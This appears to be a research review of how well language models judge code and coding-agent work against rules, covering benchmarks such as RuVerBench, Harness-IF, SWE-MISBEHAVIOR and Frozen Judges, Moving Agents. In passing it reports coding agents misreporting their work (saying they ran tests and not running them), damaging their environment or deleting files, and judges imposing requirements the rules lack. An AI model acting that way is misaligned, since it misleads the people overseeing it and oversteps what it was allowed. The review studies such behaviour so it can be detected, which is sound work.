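Over 15 runs, the model was right 81% of the time on average, 85% for C# and 77% for PHP. It gave the same result in every run for 146 of the 200 files. The model reliably found SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, and cross-site scripting, where it becomes part of a web page. Results were much less consistent for path traversal, where the input leads the program to a file outside the permitted folder. Pérez-Morera and colleagues suggest that the model recognises a misused function more easily than a missing check somewhere along the program's path.

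The 81% measures recall, although Pérez-Morera and colleagues call it accuracy. Each file had exactly one known weakness, and extra findings did not lower the score. The researchers also prompted the model to report every potential issue, however minor. A model that flagged a dozen weaknesses in every file could have scored well, and the test had no compliant files that would reveal false alarms. The researchers did not run a conventional analysis tool on the same files, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with one.

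### Design principles

Design rules concern how parts of a program relate to each other, so a violation often can't be traced to a single line, as it can with style rules and many security rules. The best-known set of design rules is SOLID, five principles for code organised into classes (a class groups data with the functions that use it). *Are We SOLID Yet?* (Pehlivan, Ergüzen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on these principles: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and CodeLlama 70B.

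They wrote 20 scenarios, four for each principle, and had GPT-4o draft code that broke the principle in each. People then revised and checked the code. Versions in four programming languages and at three levels of difficulty brought the total to 240 samples. Each model had to name the violated principle or answer "no violation". The study used four prompts. The first was a plain request, and the second added a one-line hint about each principle, such as "depends on concretes" for dependency inversion. The third asked the model to score all five principles from 0 to 5 before choosing one. The fourth asked it to look for general signs of bad design and then match them to a principle. The table shows the best prompt for each principle and its F1 across the four models.

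| Principle | What it requires | Best prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single responsibility | a class has one job | plain request | 82.6% |
| Open/closed | developers can add behaviour without editing existing code | scores for all five | 75.7% |
| Interface segregation | no class has to depend on functions it doesn't use | plain request | 61.4% |
| Liskov substitution | a subclass works wherever its parent class works | one-line hints | 52.3% |
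| Dependency inversion | high-level code relies on general interfaces, not on specific components | one-line hints | 11.8% |

No prompt was best for every principle. The prompt that began with general signs of bad design did badly throughout, with an F1 of 13.6% on the open/closed principle.

GPT-4o mini was the strongest model, with an F1 of 99.7% on single responsibility, 74.5% on open/closed and 71.1% on interface segregation. Qwen2.5-Coder came second, with 89.0% on single responsibility and 10.8% on dependency inversion. Three of the four models were of practically no use for dependency inversion. A short example shows why this principle is harder:

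```
class InvoiceService:
    def __init__(self):
        self.store = MySQLStore()
```

`InvoiceService` breaks the principle because it contains business logic but creates its own MySQL connection, so nobody can use it with another database without editing it. The usual fix is to create the connection elsewhere and pass it in. But some part of the program has to create it, and the same line is acceptable there. A judge must therefore work out what role the class plays in the program, which the line doesn't show. By contrast, when a class sends e-mail, calculates tax and writes log files, the names of its functions show that it has several jobs.

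Accuracy fell as the code became longer and had more branches. On the open/closed principle, it dropped from 64.8% on easy samples to 18.0% on hard ones. On Liskov substitution and dependency inversion, it was below 25% on both moderate and hard samples. All the code was written for the test, so even the hard samples may be simpler than an ordinary class in a large company's software.

The study has two further limits. First, Pehlivan and colleagues also wrote corrected versions of the code, but they seem not to have scored the models on them, because 20 scenarios in four languages at three levels make up all 240 samples, and running those samples through four models with four prompts gives all 3,840 replies. If so, the study did not measure false alarms on good code. Second, the models often ignored the required output format, and the researchers had to read and label 1,431 replies by hand.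 Newer models follow formats much more reliably, so that problem has mostly gone, but the ranking of the principles may have stayed accurate for longer.

### Code smells in newer tests

Two studies from 2026 support this, although they tested code smells rather than the SOLID principles. Code smells are signs of poor design that don't stop a program from working. *Beyond Strict Rules* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder with conventional detection tools. All four models found between 80% and 85% of overly large classes, while one conventional tool found 92% and another 61%. Precision varied more, from 95% for Llama 3.3 to 50% for GPT-5 mini, even though GPT-5 mini is newer.

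All four models struggled with shotgun surgery, where one change to the program requires small edits in many places, and with refused bequest, where a subclass has little use for what it inherits. Shotgun surgery is by definition spread over several files. More surprisingly, the models also struggled with the long parameter list, a function that takes too many inputs. Any program can count inputs, but the judge doesn't have the number that the human labellers considered too many.

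The other study, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Java Code Smell Detection* (Ghadimi, Şahin and colleagues, June 2026), tested seven models on 1,000 snippets from 20 open-source projects. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open ones. Each had to give every snippet one of five labels: clean, long method, data class (a class that holds data and does little else), feature envy (a function that mainly uses another class's data) or god class (a class that controls too much of the program).

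The best model identified 92.6% of the long methods, but models identified only 6.1% to 42.6% of the feature envy cases and 2.0% to 38.9% of the god classes. GPT-OSS 120B chose the right label most often, 58.0% of the time, but its lead of 1.8 percentage points over GPT-4o was not statistically significant.

On the simpler question of whether a snippet had any smell, Llama 3.3 70B did best, with 70.7% accuracy and an F1 of 76.4%. These figures imply that it correctly flagged about 474 snippets and correctly passed about 233. If half the snippets were clean, which fits the dataset being described as balanced, Llama found about 95% of the smells but also flagged about 53% of the clean code. In everyday code, where most functions are clean, few of its warnings would be worth reading. Ghadimi and colleagues also attribute its lead to a tendency to flag many snippets.

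The two studies seem to disagree about large classes, which are much the same as god classes. Llama 3.3 found 83% of large classes in *Beyond Strict Rules*, but no model in the June benchmark found even 40% of god classes. The answer format may explain part of the gap. A god class usually contains long methods too, and a model that could give only one label got no credit for choosing "long method". The labels also came from different people, who used different definitions. It is therefore hard to predict a model's score for a code smell on one dataset from its score on another.

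### Architectural decisions

Many software teams use short documents to record important design decisions, such as storing all data in one database or letting services communicate only through a message queue. Su and colleagues collected 980 of these documents from 109 open-source projects and extracted 1,317 decisions that the projects had accepted or proposed. Marco-o1, a small reasoning model, first judged whether the code complied with each decision, violated it, or didn't provide enough information to tell. Three other small models then reviewed its verdicts. The table gives the results for the 305 decisions that experts checked.

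| Model | Accuracy | Recall on violations | Precision on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 91.1% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.4% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral NeMo | 85.2% | 77% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 85% | 87% |

The published recall figures are consistent with only one split of the sample: 179 compliant decisions, 65 violations and 61 that the code could not settle ("insufficient"). A judge that always answered "compliant" would have been right 59% of the time. With only 65 violations, the recall figures are rough, and Qwen3's lead over Marco-o1 amounts to three violations. All four models had their lowest F1 on "insufficient", between 71% and 79%.

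The study's design makes these results hard to trust, though they are impressive for such small models on such abstract rules. The three reviewing models saw Marco-o1's verdict and reasons, then agreed or disagreed. Su and colleagues interpret the four models' kappa of 0.72 as a sign that models read architectural decisions consistently, but it may mostly show that models tend to accept an answer they are shown. Qwen3, which is about twice the size of Marco-o1, gave almost the same verdicts. The accuracy figures have the same weakness, because the experts also saw the models' answers before choosing a label.

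The scores may also have been raised because the study counted a decision as violated when the five retrieved snippets showed no trace of it. Marco-o1 passed all 179 compliant decisions, but the experts reviewed the same snippets. If the search had missed the relevant code, both could have called a compliant project a violation, and the study would have counted Marco-o1's answer as correct. The 91.1% therefore measures how well Marco-o1 applied the definitions to the retrieved snippets, not how often it was right about the project.

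Of the 92 decisions that at least one model got wrong, Su and colleagues classed 39 as concerning infrastructure and deployment, such as the configuration of cloud servers, 24 as broad principles or intentions, and 16 as concerning communication between parts of the system. These counts don't support their conclusion that infrastructure decisions are the hardest, because we would also need to know how common each type was among all 305 decisions. Infrastructure decisions were 42% of the 92, and if they were also 42% of the 305, they would be no harder than average. The causes of the errors are more informative. In 41 cases, a model misread the decision itself, often by treating partial compliance as full compliance. In 26, it needed information that was not in the code.

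### Database rules

The best evidence on stronger models comes from a master's thesis, *Detecting SQL Antipatterns in jOOQ Database Access Code Using Large Language Models* (Isberg, 2026). jOOQ is a Java library for building database queries, and an antipattern is a common solution that tends to cause trouble later. Conventional tools have difficulty finding antipatterns in jOOQ code because the program assembles its queries piece by piece while it runs. Isberg read the code of 61 open-source projects and labelled 1,562 antipatterns. Seven kinds were common enough to test.

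Four models from around the start of 2026 received the same files and a written definition of each antipattern. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each had an F1 of 88% and cost between $12 and $30 to run on 823 files. The smaller gpt-oss-120B had an F1 of 83% and cost $1.49. More elaborate prompts, including ones that asked for reasoning, did not consistently improve the results. Isberg then built a tool around Claude Opus 4.5 and tested it on 20 other projects. To count as correct, the tool had to find the right antipattern in roughly the right lines.

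| Antipattern | What breaks the rule | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Flavors | listing a column's allowed values in its definition instead of a separate table | 97% | 97% |
| Implicit Columns | fetching every column of a table | 96% | 97% |
| Rounding Errors | storing exact amounts, such as money, in an approximate number type | 90% | 90% |
| ID Required | naming a table's key just "id", or adding an artificial key that it doesn't need | 86% | 96% |
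| Keyless Entry | referring to another table without declaring the link | 69% | 86% |
| Poor Man's Search Engine | searching text by matching patterns | 68% | 68% |
| Fear of the Unknown | mishandling missing values, for example by storing an empty text instead | 48% | 82% |

The last two columns differ because many of the tool's apparent false alarms were mistakes in the original labels. Isberg examined all 76 and found that the label was wrong in 52, including 23 of the 24 for Fear of the Unknown. Isberg had labelled with unusual care, using a decision diagram for each antipattern, and when he or she relabelled 128 files a month later, the two rounds agreed with a kappa of 0.83. But one person can miss the same violation twice, and the model found violations that Isberg had probably missed both times.

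The corrected scores are somewhat too favourable. Isberg re-examined only the cases where the tool and the labels disagreed, so violations that both had missed were not counted, and he acknowledges that such corrections favour the tool. Nine of the 52 were also matters of opinion, about whether columns that stored usernames should be linked to the table of users, as the tool suggested. The true F1 probably lies between the original 88% and the corrected 93%.

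The tool scored low on Poor Man's Search Engine because it reported faulty search conditions on consecutive lines as one problem, while Isberg had labelled each condition separately. In a second test, the tool only had to decide whether a file contained the antipattern, and its F1 was 95%. Recall can therefore look poor even if the judge finds every problem, because the judge and the labels count problems differently.

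### What makes a rule hard

How hard a rule is to judge depends largely on where the evidence is. A model can identify a long method from the method alone. To identify feature envy, it needs information about which data belong to which class, and to identify shotgun surgery, it would need the rest of the program.

Rules that are hard for a judge aren't always hard for a program. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) describes architectural rules as statements of which parts of a system may depend on which. *ContextCov* (2026), a tool that turns written instructions for coding agents into automatic checks, tests such rules by building a map of which file uses which. The map lets a program find a forbidden dependency, a module in the wrong place, or a circular dependency, in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. A judge that sees only A can't detect the circular dependency.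 *ContextCov* uses a model only for architectural rules about intent, such as which component should be responsible for a task, and labels the result a "possible" violation.

Other rules are hard because their wording leaves something out. The rule on long parameter lists, for example, has no stated limit. Half of the original false alarms for Keyless Entry came from tables that log past events. Isberg had not counted missing links in these tables as violations, because the tables may refer to records that no longer exist. This exception wasn't in the prompt, so the tool applied the rule as written. A human reviewer might have guessed the exception from experience, and a model sometimes will too, but stating it in the prompt is much safer.

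The amount of code also matters. The Python models missed more violations in batches of 25, and all the SOLID models did worse on longer samples, even though the input contained the violation. This affects simple rules too, as the six commas Gemini overlooked show. A model may be able to recognize a violation and still not check every place where one could occur. For rules that can be broken in many places, a linter or a separate question about each function is likely to help more than a better explanation of the rule.

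Missing evidence is sometimes easy to supply. A model can't judge Keyless Entry from one file, because the verdict depends on whether the other table has a key to link to. Isberg added the file that defines all the keys to each prompt about the database's structure. With that file included, the tool found 35 of the 36 labelled violations, and the one apparent miss was an error in the labels.

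## How well do models check project rules against a coding agent's work?

A judge that grades a coding agent often has to examine how the agent worked as well as the code it produced, because many project rules concern the process. The judge reads a trajectory, the record of everything the agent wrote, every tool call it made (a request to read a file, edit one or run a command) and every result. For example, a rule may require the agent to read a file before editing it. The finished code doesn't show whether the agent did so, so the judge has to find every edit in the trajectory and look for an earlier read of the same file.

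A judge must find every change to confirm that an agent ran the tests after each one, and it must search the whole record to conclude that the agent never ran them. Most violations are omissions of this sort. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) counted 8,440 violations by 12 models working as coding agents in *Harness-IF*. In 77% of them, the agent did not fully do what a rule required. This share is high mainly because most project rules require actions.

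An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence, since the agent may say it will run the tests and then not run them. *Skill Coverage* (2026) checks whether agents follow instruction files called skills. It does not accept an agent's closing claim of compliance as proof unless the rule is about the closing message itself.

### RuVerBench

Peng and colleagues tested this ability directly with their June 2026 benchmark, RuVerBench. Its coding part has 843 items from 210 programming tasks. Each item pairs one trajectory, the record of an agent's work on a task, with one rule, called a rubric. The rules come from the developer's system prompt, the user's request, project files such as AGENTS.md, and tool descriptions. The trajectories average 49,400 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the longest have 180 turns. According to the final labels, which two independent groups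 of people drew up, the agent kept the rule in 698 coding items and broke it in 145.

Eighteen models each received a trajectory and a rubric and had to return a short reason and a verdict. All except the oldest, Llama 3.1 8B, reasoned at length beforehand. The table gives the balanced accuracy of ten of the models. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four category scores.

| Model | Overall | System and project rules | Tool use | Planning | Requested task |
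|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 89.7% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5% | 87.3% | 90.3% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0% | 89.0% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.8% | 81.0% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 72.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 75.3% | 87.1% |
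| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.1% | 75.6% | 73.6% | 74.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.0% | 70.2% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 62.8% | 56.8% |

GPT-5.4 came close to the human reference of 90.5%, which averages the scores of hired specialists (94.8%) and an internal group (86.2%). The comparison favours people because wherever the two groups agreed, their answer became the label. *AgentLens* (2026), a system for reviewing coding trajectories, also reports that in informal trials a model judge seemed to agree with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other.

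The order of the leading models is less certain. With 145 violations in four categories, each score has a 95% margin of error of roughly 3 to 4 points, so GPT-5.4's 2.9-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due to chance.

A model that scores 89% can also raise many false alarms. If GPT-5.4 were right 89.4% of the time on both violations and compliant items, it would catch about 130 of the 145 violations and wrongly flag about 74 of the 698 compliant items, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong. The real share is probably higher, because GPT-5.4 was stricter than the other leading models on coding items.

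### Partial evidence and extra requirements

Peng and colleagues compared the judges' wrong verdicts with the human explanations and found two main errors. One was accepting partial evidence. For example, a rubric required the agent to parameterise similar tests, which means writing one test that runs on many inputs instead of many near-copies. GPT-5.4 passed the work after finding some parameterised tests, even though other repetitive tests remained.

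Judges also make the opposite error of adding requirements that the rubric does not contain, as they do on short programs. When judging coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 often treated steps as required even though they were optional or their conditions never arose. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps.

In other cases, the judge seems to have replaced the written rule with a more familiar one. One rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English answer because the user had written in English. Another required the agent to read a file before editing it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed an agent that skipped this step because it had just created the file. Many developers would allow that exception, but it wasn't in the rule.

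GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only about a fifth of their coding errors. Most mistakes therefore come from the individual model rather than from rubrics that are too hard for all three, so a second model may catch errors that the first would repeat every time.

### How large does a difference have to be?

Peng and colleagues also tested changes in method on six models, using a fixed 20% of the benchmark, or about 170 coding items. Only about 29 of these items are violations.

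Suppose that violations are equally common in all four categories. The planning category then has 3 violations and 15 compliant items. One changed verdict on one of those three violations moves recall in the category by 33 points, its balanced accuracy by 17 and the overall score by 4. More generally, if a new prompt changes a share *d* of the verdicts, the standard error of the change in the overall score is about

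√( *d* ÷ 64 × sum of (1/*v* + 1/*c*) over the four categories )

where *v* and *c* are the numbers of violations and compliant items in a category. The 64 comes from averaging two accuracies in each of four categories. With 11, 3, 4 and 11 violations and 53, 15, 19 and 53 compliant items, the sum is 0.92. If 15% to 20% of the verdicts change, the 95% margin is 9 to 11 points. A difference of less than about 10 points is therefore weak evidence of how the models would do on other trajectories.

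Repeated runs with the same prompt varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.1 points. This spread reflects only the model's randomness on the same items, not how much the result depends on which items were sampled.

### Strict and flexible prompts

The strict prompt told the judge to fail any work whose compliance was implicit, ambiguous or partial, while the flexible prompt told it to accept different wording or ordering. The table shows how each prompt, and a majority vote over repeated calls, changed the overall coding score.

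| Model | Score on all 843 items | Flexible prompt | Strict prompt | 3 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3% | −2.5 | −9.2 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3% | −8.1 | −1.0 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8% | −4.1 | −4.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7% | +1.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.1% | −5.6 | +8.5 | +0.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.0% | −5.2 | +11.8 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

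Only Qwen's gain of 11.8 points exceeds the margin, and one such result in twelve comparisons could easily be chance. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The table only partly supports this, since Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six models, had the second-largest change.

The strict prompt lowered the scores of the three stronger models and raised those of the three weaker ones. Perhaps the weaker models had been passing too many violations and the strict prompt made them catch more, while it led the stronger models to flag compliant work. The overall scores can't confirm this, because they combine missed violations with false alarms. A team can't assume that a strict prompt that helps one model will help another.

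### Several rubrics in one call

Checking ten rules in ten separate calls means processing the same long trajectory ten times. Combining rules in one call avoids this repetition, but it lowered accuracy on coding trajectories. All six models lost accuracy with four or five rubrics in a call. With five, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points, Seed 2.0 Pro 26, DeepSeek V4 Flash 32 and GLM-5.1 35. With two, these four models lost between 2 points (Seed) and 20 (Kimi).

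Most of the losses at four or five rubrics are well above 10 points. But Peng and colleagues grouped the results by the number of rubrics actually in each call, so each figure probably rests on only part of the 170 items. This may explain some odd results, such as one weaker model's gain of 6.6 points with three rubrics. The general pattern is still convincing because it appears in every model.

Batching did much less harm on the benchmark's research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. No model lost more than 2 points on them with four rubrics per call. The harm seems to come from combining many questions with a long, scattered record. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (November 2026) nevertheless checks each agent attempt against 28 rubrics in two calls, far more per call than Peng and colleagues tested.

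### What voting can correct

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls reduces random errors but reinforces errors the judge makes on most calls. If the calls are independent and each is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For a rubric on which a single call is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If a single call is right only 40% of the time, these figures are 35% and 32%.

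Voting helped GPT-OSS 120B on some rubrics and hurt it on others. On 80% of the rubrics, it was right in most of nine runs, and voting brought its accuracy there close to 100%. On the other 20%, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. Its overall score rose slightly with three votes, then dropped below its single-vote score. For the other models, most of the gain came within three to five votes. Voting changes few verdicts, so these small gains are hard to distinguish from zero for any single model, but five of the six models improved.

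### High agreement on rare violations

A judge can agree with people almost all the time and still find none of the violations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents. Programs detect seven by comparing files, for example to see whether the agent deleted one it should have left alone. A judge checks the other four in the execution log. Three annotators labelled 200 runs. The table compares their majority label with the verdicts of three judges, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

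| Judge | Read the right files | Followed the instructions | Left the environment intact | Avoided wasting resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% (0.85) | 72.0% (0.37) | 92.5% (−0.01) | 93.5% (−0.02) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% (0.08) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% (−0.01) | 70.5% (−0.03) | 74.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

For the file check, Gemini had a list of the files that the agent had to read, and its verdicts were excellent. Whether the agent followed instructions was harder to judge because this required tracking the agent's actions from start to finish.

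Claude's results in the last two columns are less impressive than they look, because the kappas are low. Agreement of 98% means four disagreements in 200 runs. Suppose the annotators found two violations and the judge flagged two different runs. Agreement would be 98% and kappa would be −0.01, as in the table, but recall would be zero. Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations, which lets a few disagreements pull the figure down. That is true, but a judge that found a good share of the violations would still have a higher kappa. If the annotators and the judge had each flagged four runs and agreed on two of them, agreement would again be 98%, but kappa would be 0.49.

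Gemini 3 Flash, the benchmark's main judge, judged that one agent damaged its environment in 53% of the runs that involved executing or testing code. The comparison with human labels does not really support figures like this, because Gemini did no better than chance at identifying the runs that people flagged for such damage. Its disagreements with people were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs.

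### Fixed checks alongside a judge

Programs can check some rules about an agent's work. *AgentLens*, for instance, uses fixed checks to confirm that the agent changed the files it was supposed to change and no others. In *Harness-IF*, Huang and colleagues gave 12 agents 60 tasks with 25 to 35 rules each and obtained 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts over three rounds. Fixed checks, such as text patterns, file comparisons and test commands, decided only about 13% of them. GPT-5.2 decided 68.5% by a majority of three votes, and in another 18% a program narrowed down the candidates before the model decided.

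The evidence that these verdicts are right is weak. In an earlier set-up with five votes, the verdicts matched human labels in 69% of 919 cases. Huang and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a second opinion on 200 of GPT-5.2's verdicts. Both models gave a usable verdict in only 116 cases, and they agreed on 62% of those, with a kappa of 0.16. Changing the judge shifted individual agents' pass rates by between −40 and +33 points. The samples behind these shifts were small, but the best and worst agents in the benchmark were only 13.7 points apart.

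Huang and colleagues' main finding, that agents are worse at following rules that go against their usual habits, is more dependable, because it can be tested using the fixed checks alone. For the average agent, accuracy on those rules was 5.8 points below its accuracy on all rules. Among the 5,013 verdicts that came only from fixed checks, which a judge's errors can't have affected, the gap was 13.1 points, and it was positive for all 12 agents.

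For rules without a fixed check, *Skill Coverage* describes a safer procedure. Two people first label a sample independently to see whether they interpret the rubric the same way. The judge then labels the same sample, and the prompt is final only after the judge's verdicts have been compared with the two people's labels.

### When the agent changes

A team may test its judge on one version of an agent and then use it on the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that the judge's errors change with the agent even when the judge and its prompt stay the same. The main experiment used patches (proposed code changes) for 250 real software issues, written by 35 configurations of one coding agent, mostly with different underlying models. Each judge saw the issue and the patch, but not the agent's trajectory, and predicted whether the patch resolved the issue. The projects' tests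 supplied the ground truth, so a violation here is a patch that fails them.

The judges included some of the newest models tested in this role. For the median agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol caught 60% of the failing patches and wrongly flagged 22% of the passing ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older GPT-5 mini each caught only 34% of the failing patches and wrongly flagged 10% and 13% of the passing ones, respectively. These results are much worse than those on RuVerBench, but predicting whether a patch will pass hidden tests is a different task from checking whether an agent followed a rule.

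The judges caught the smallest share of failing patches when the patches came from the best agents. On the same issues, they accepted failing patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li later found the same pattern in eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands. Faulty tests don't seem to explain the pattern. GPT-5.5, which saw the official solution but not the test results, disagreed with the tests on 23% of the failing patches that most judges had accepted. These disagreements were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones.

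Persuasive final messages don't seem to explain it either. Li showed the judges some patches with the agent's final message and some without. Including the message changed the acceptance rate for failing patches by −1.5 to +0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Changing error rates undermine a common correction. If a team knows its judge's recall and false-alarm rate, it can estimate the true violation rate:

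estimated true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge has 60% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate on the old agent, which fails on 45% of tasks. The measured failure rate is 38%, which the formula correctly converts back to 45%. The new agent fails on 40%, but its failures are more convincing, so recall drops to 50% and the measured rate is 32%. The measured rates show a 6-point improvement, close to the true 5. With the old error rates, the formula puts the new agent's failure rate at 30%, which makes the improvement 15 points. The division in the formula enlarges every error, especially for weak judges. Li found that this correction made the result worse in 59 of 60 comparisons between successive versions, and that the average error grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

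*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern but interprets it differently. An agent explores the project and writes about ten criteria for each task. GPT-5.4 then checks a patch against all of them in one call, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets. Across 7,291 patches from 15 systems, the average score was 0.84 for passing patches and 0.51 for failing ones. The gap between passing and failing patches was 0.48 for the weakest system and 0.06 for the strongest.

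Gerek and colleagues attribute the high scores of failing patches partly to credit for nearly correct work. The test records give this some support, since the strongest system's failing patches were much more likely to pass at least some of the required tests. However, stronger systems also scored higher among failing patches that passed none of these tests, and the tests can't show whether those patches were closer to correct. How close a patch came matters little for a yes-or-no rule, because a patch that almost complies still violates the rule.

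The wording of the criteria also affected these scores more than the judge's randomness did. GPT-5.4's scores had an average standard deviation of 0.02 when it judged the same patch five times against the same criteria, and 0.08 when the agent wrote new criteria for the same task. With moderate reasoning before the verdict, the share of verdicts that varied between runs rose from 4.8% to 6.9%.

A judge sometimes appears wrong because it enforces a rule that the ground-truth labels ignore. Li also tested judges on conversations between customers and two older models acting as service agents. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and answer the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o much less often, but the labels depended only on whether the database was correct at the end. By those labels, GPT-4o was 9 points worse than Claude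 at handling retail customers, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 18 points better. Nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited the rule about turns. Li had asked the judges whether the agent followed the policy, so GPT-6 Sol was arguably right to reject those conversations, even though they were labeled successful.

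## Why do models flag code that breaks no rule?

Some apparent false alarms are violations that the labels missed. For example, GPT-6 Sol rejected conversations that did break the rule on tool calls. Other false alarms are mistakes, and how many a model makes depends partly on what the prompt asks for besides the verdict.

Jin and Chen tested this on 737 short Python tasks from three public collections: HumanEval (164 tasks), MBPP (533) and QuixBugs (40). Each task has a written description, a correct program and a buggy one. The description serves as the rule, so a buggy program is a violation and a rejected correct program is a false alarm. Five models judged every program with each of three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, and the second also asked for an explanation. The third, the full prompt, asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was NO, an explanation and a corrected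 program. Each cell in the table gives the HumanEval results for the three prompts in that order.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Missed bugs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 58.5% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% → 0% | 86% → 71% → 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 34.1% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 1.2% → 0.6% | 86% → 82% → 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 23.2% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 7.3% → 5.5% | 83% → 85% → 80% |
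| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% → 31.1% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 14.6% → 4.9% | 79% → 77% → 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 86.6% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.7% → 6.1% | 63% → 53% → 55% |

The full prompt raised every model's false-alarm rate on every collection, by 4 to 52 points over the verdict-only prompt. GPT-4o changed most. On HumanEval, it caught the four bugs it had missed with the verdict-only prompt, but it also rejected 77 more correct programs.

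Asking for an explanation without a fix more than doubled GPT-4o's false alarms on HumanEval. With the same prompt, Mistral raised fewer false alarms on all three collections but missed more than twice as many bugs on HumanEval.

The direction of the change is better established than the rates. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), a smaller earlier study, used the same three kinds of prompt on correct programs only. GPT-4o rejected 48%, 78% and 89% of the HumanEval solutions, 16 to 21 points more than in the later study. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) also used these solutions, with a prompt that asked for corrections. GPT-4o rejected 58% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 33%. Model updates and small differences in wording may explain such gaps, so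 none of these figures is a fixed property of a model.

### A lower bar or worse judgement?

The fall in GPT-4o's balanced accuracy from 86% to 63% looks like a loss of ability to tell correct programs from buggy ones. But a stricter standard can produce the same fall by itself. Suppose that each program arouses some degree of suspicion and the model answers NO whenever the suspicion exceeds a bar. Suppose also that suspicion follows a bell curve for correct programs and another curve of the same width, further up the scale, for buggy ones. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is then

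d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o had a recall of 97.6% and a false-alarm rate of 26.2%, so d′ is 1.97 + 0.64 = 2.61. If the curves stay where they are and the bar drops until the model rejects 73.2% of correct programs, the formula predicts a recall of 99.9%. That is about 0.1 missed bugs in 164, and GPT-4o missed none.

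A lower threshold for rejecting code therefore explains GPT-4o's whole loss of balanced accuracy. The lower threshold hurt because GPT-4o had missed only four bugs with the verdict-only prompt, so nearly every additional rejection was of a correct program.

The other models fit this explanation fairly well. From the verdict-only prompt to the full prompt, d′ rose from 2.6 to 2.9 for Claude, stayed at 2.0 for Gemini, and fell from 1.9 to 1.7 for Mistral and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama. With 164 pairs of programs, changes of this size could be due to chance. On QuixBugs, however, Llama's false-alarm rate rose from 52.5% to 77.5% and its rate of missed bugs rose from 27.5% to 30%. Its balanced accuracy there with the full prompt was 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing, but QuixBugs has only 40 tasks.

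### What could have lowered the bar

Writing a long criticism can't have led the models to reject code in these answers, because the prompts asked for the verdict first and a language model writes its text in order. None of the five models reasons at length by default either.

The models read the whole prompt before answering, so the request itself is the more likely cause. Asking for a fix suggests that the code is broken. Two of the three steps in the full prompt apply only if the answer is NO. In the text models learn from, people who ask for a fix also usually have faulty code. The request may also change the standard the model applies. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a richer prompt can imply a review of good practice or performance, even though the question is still whether the program meets its description.

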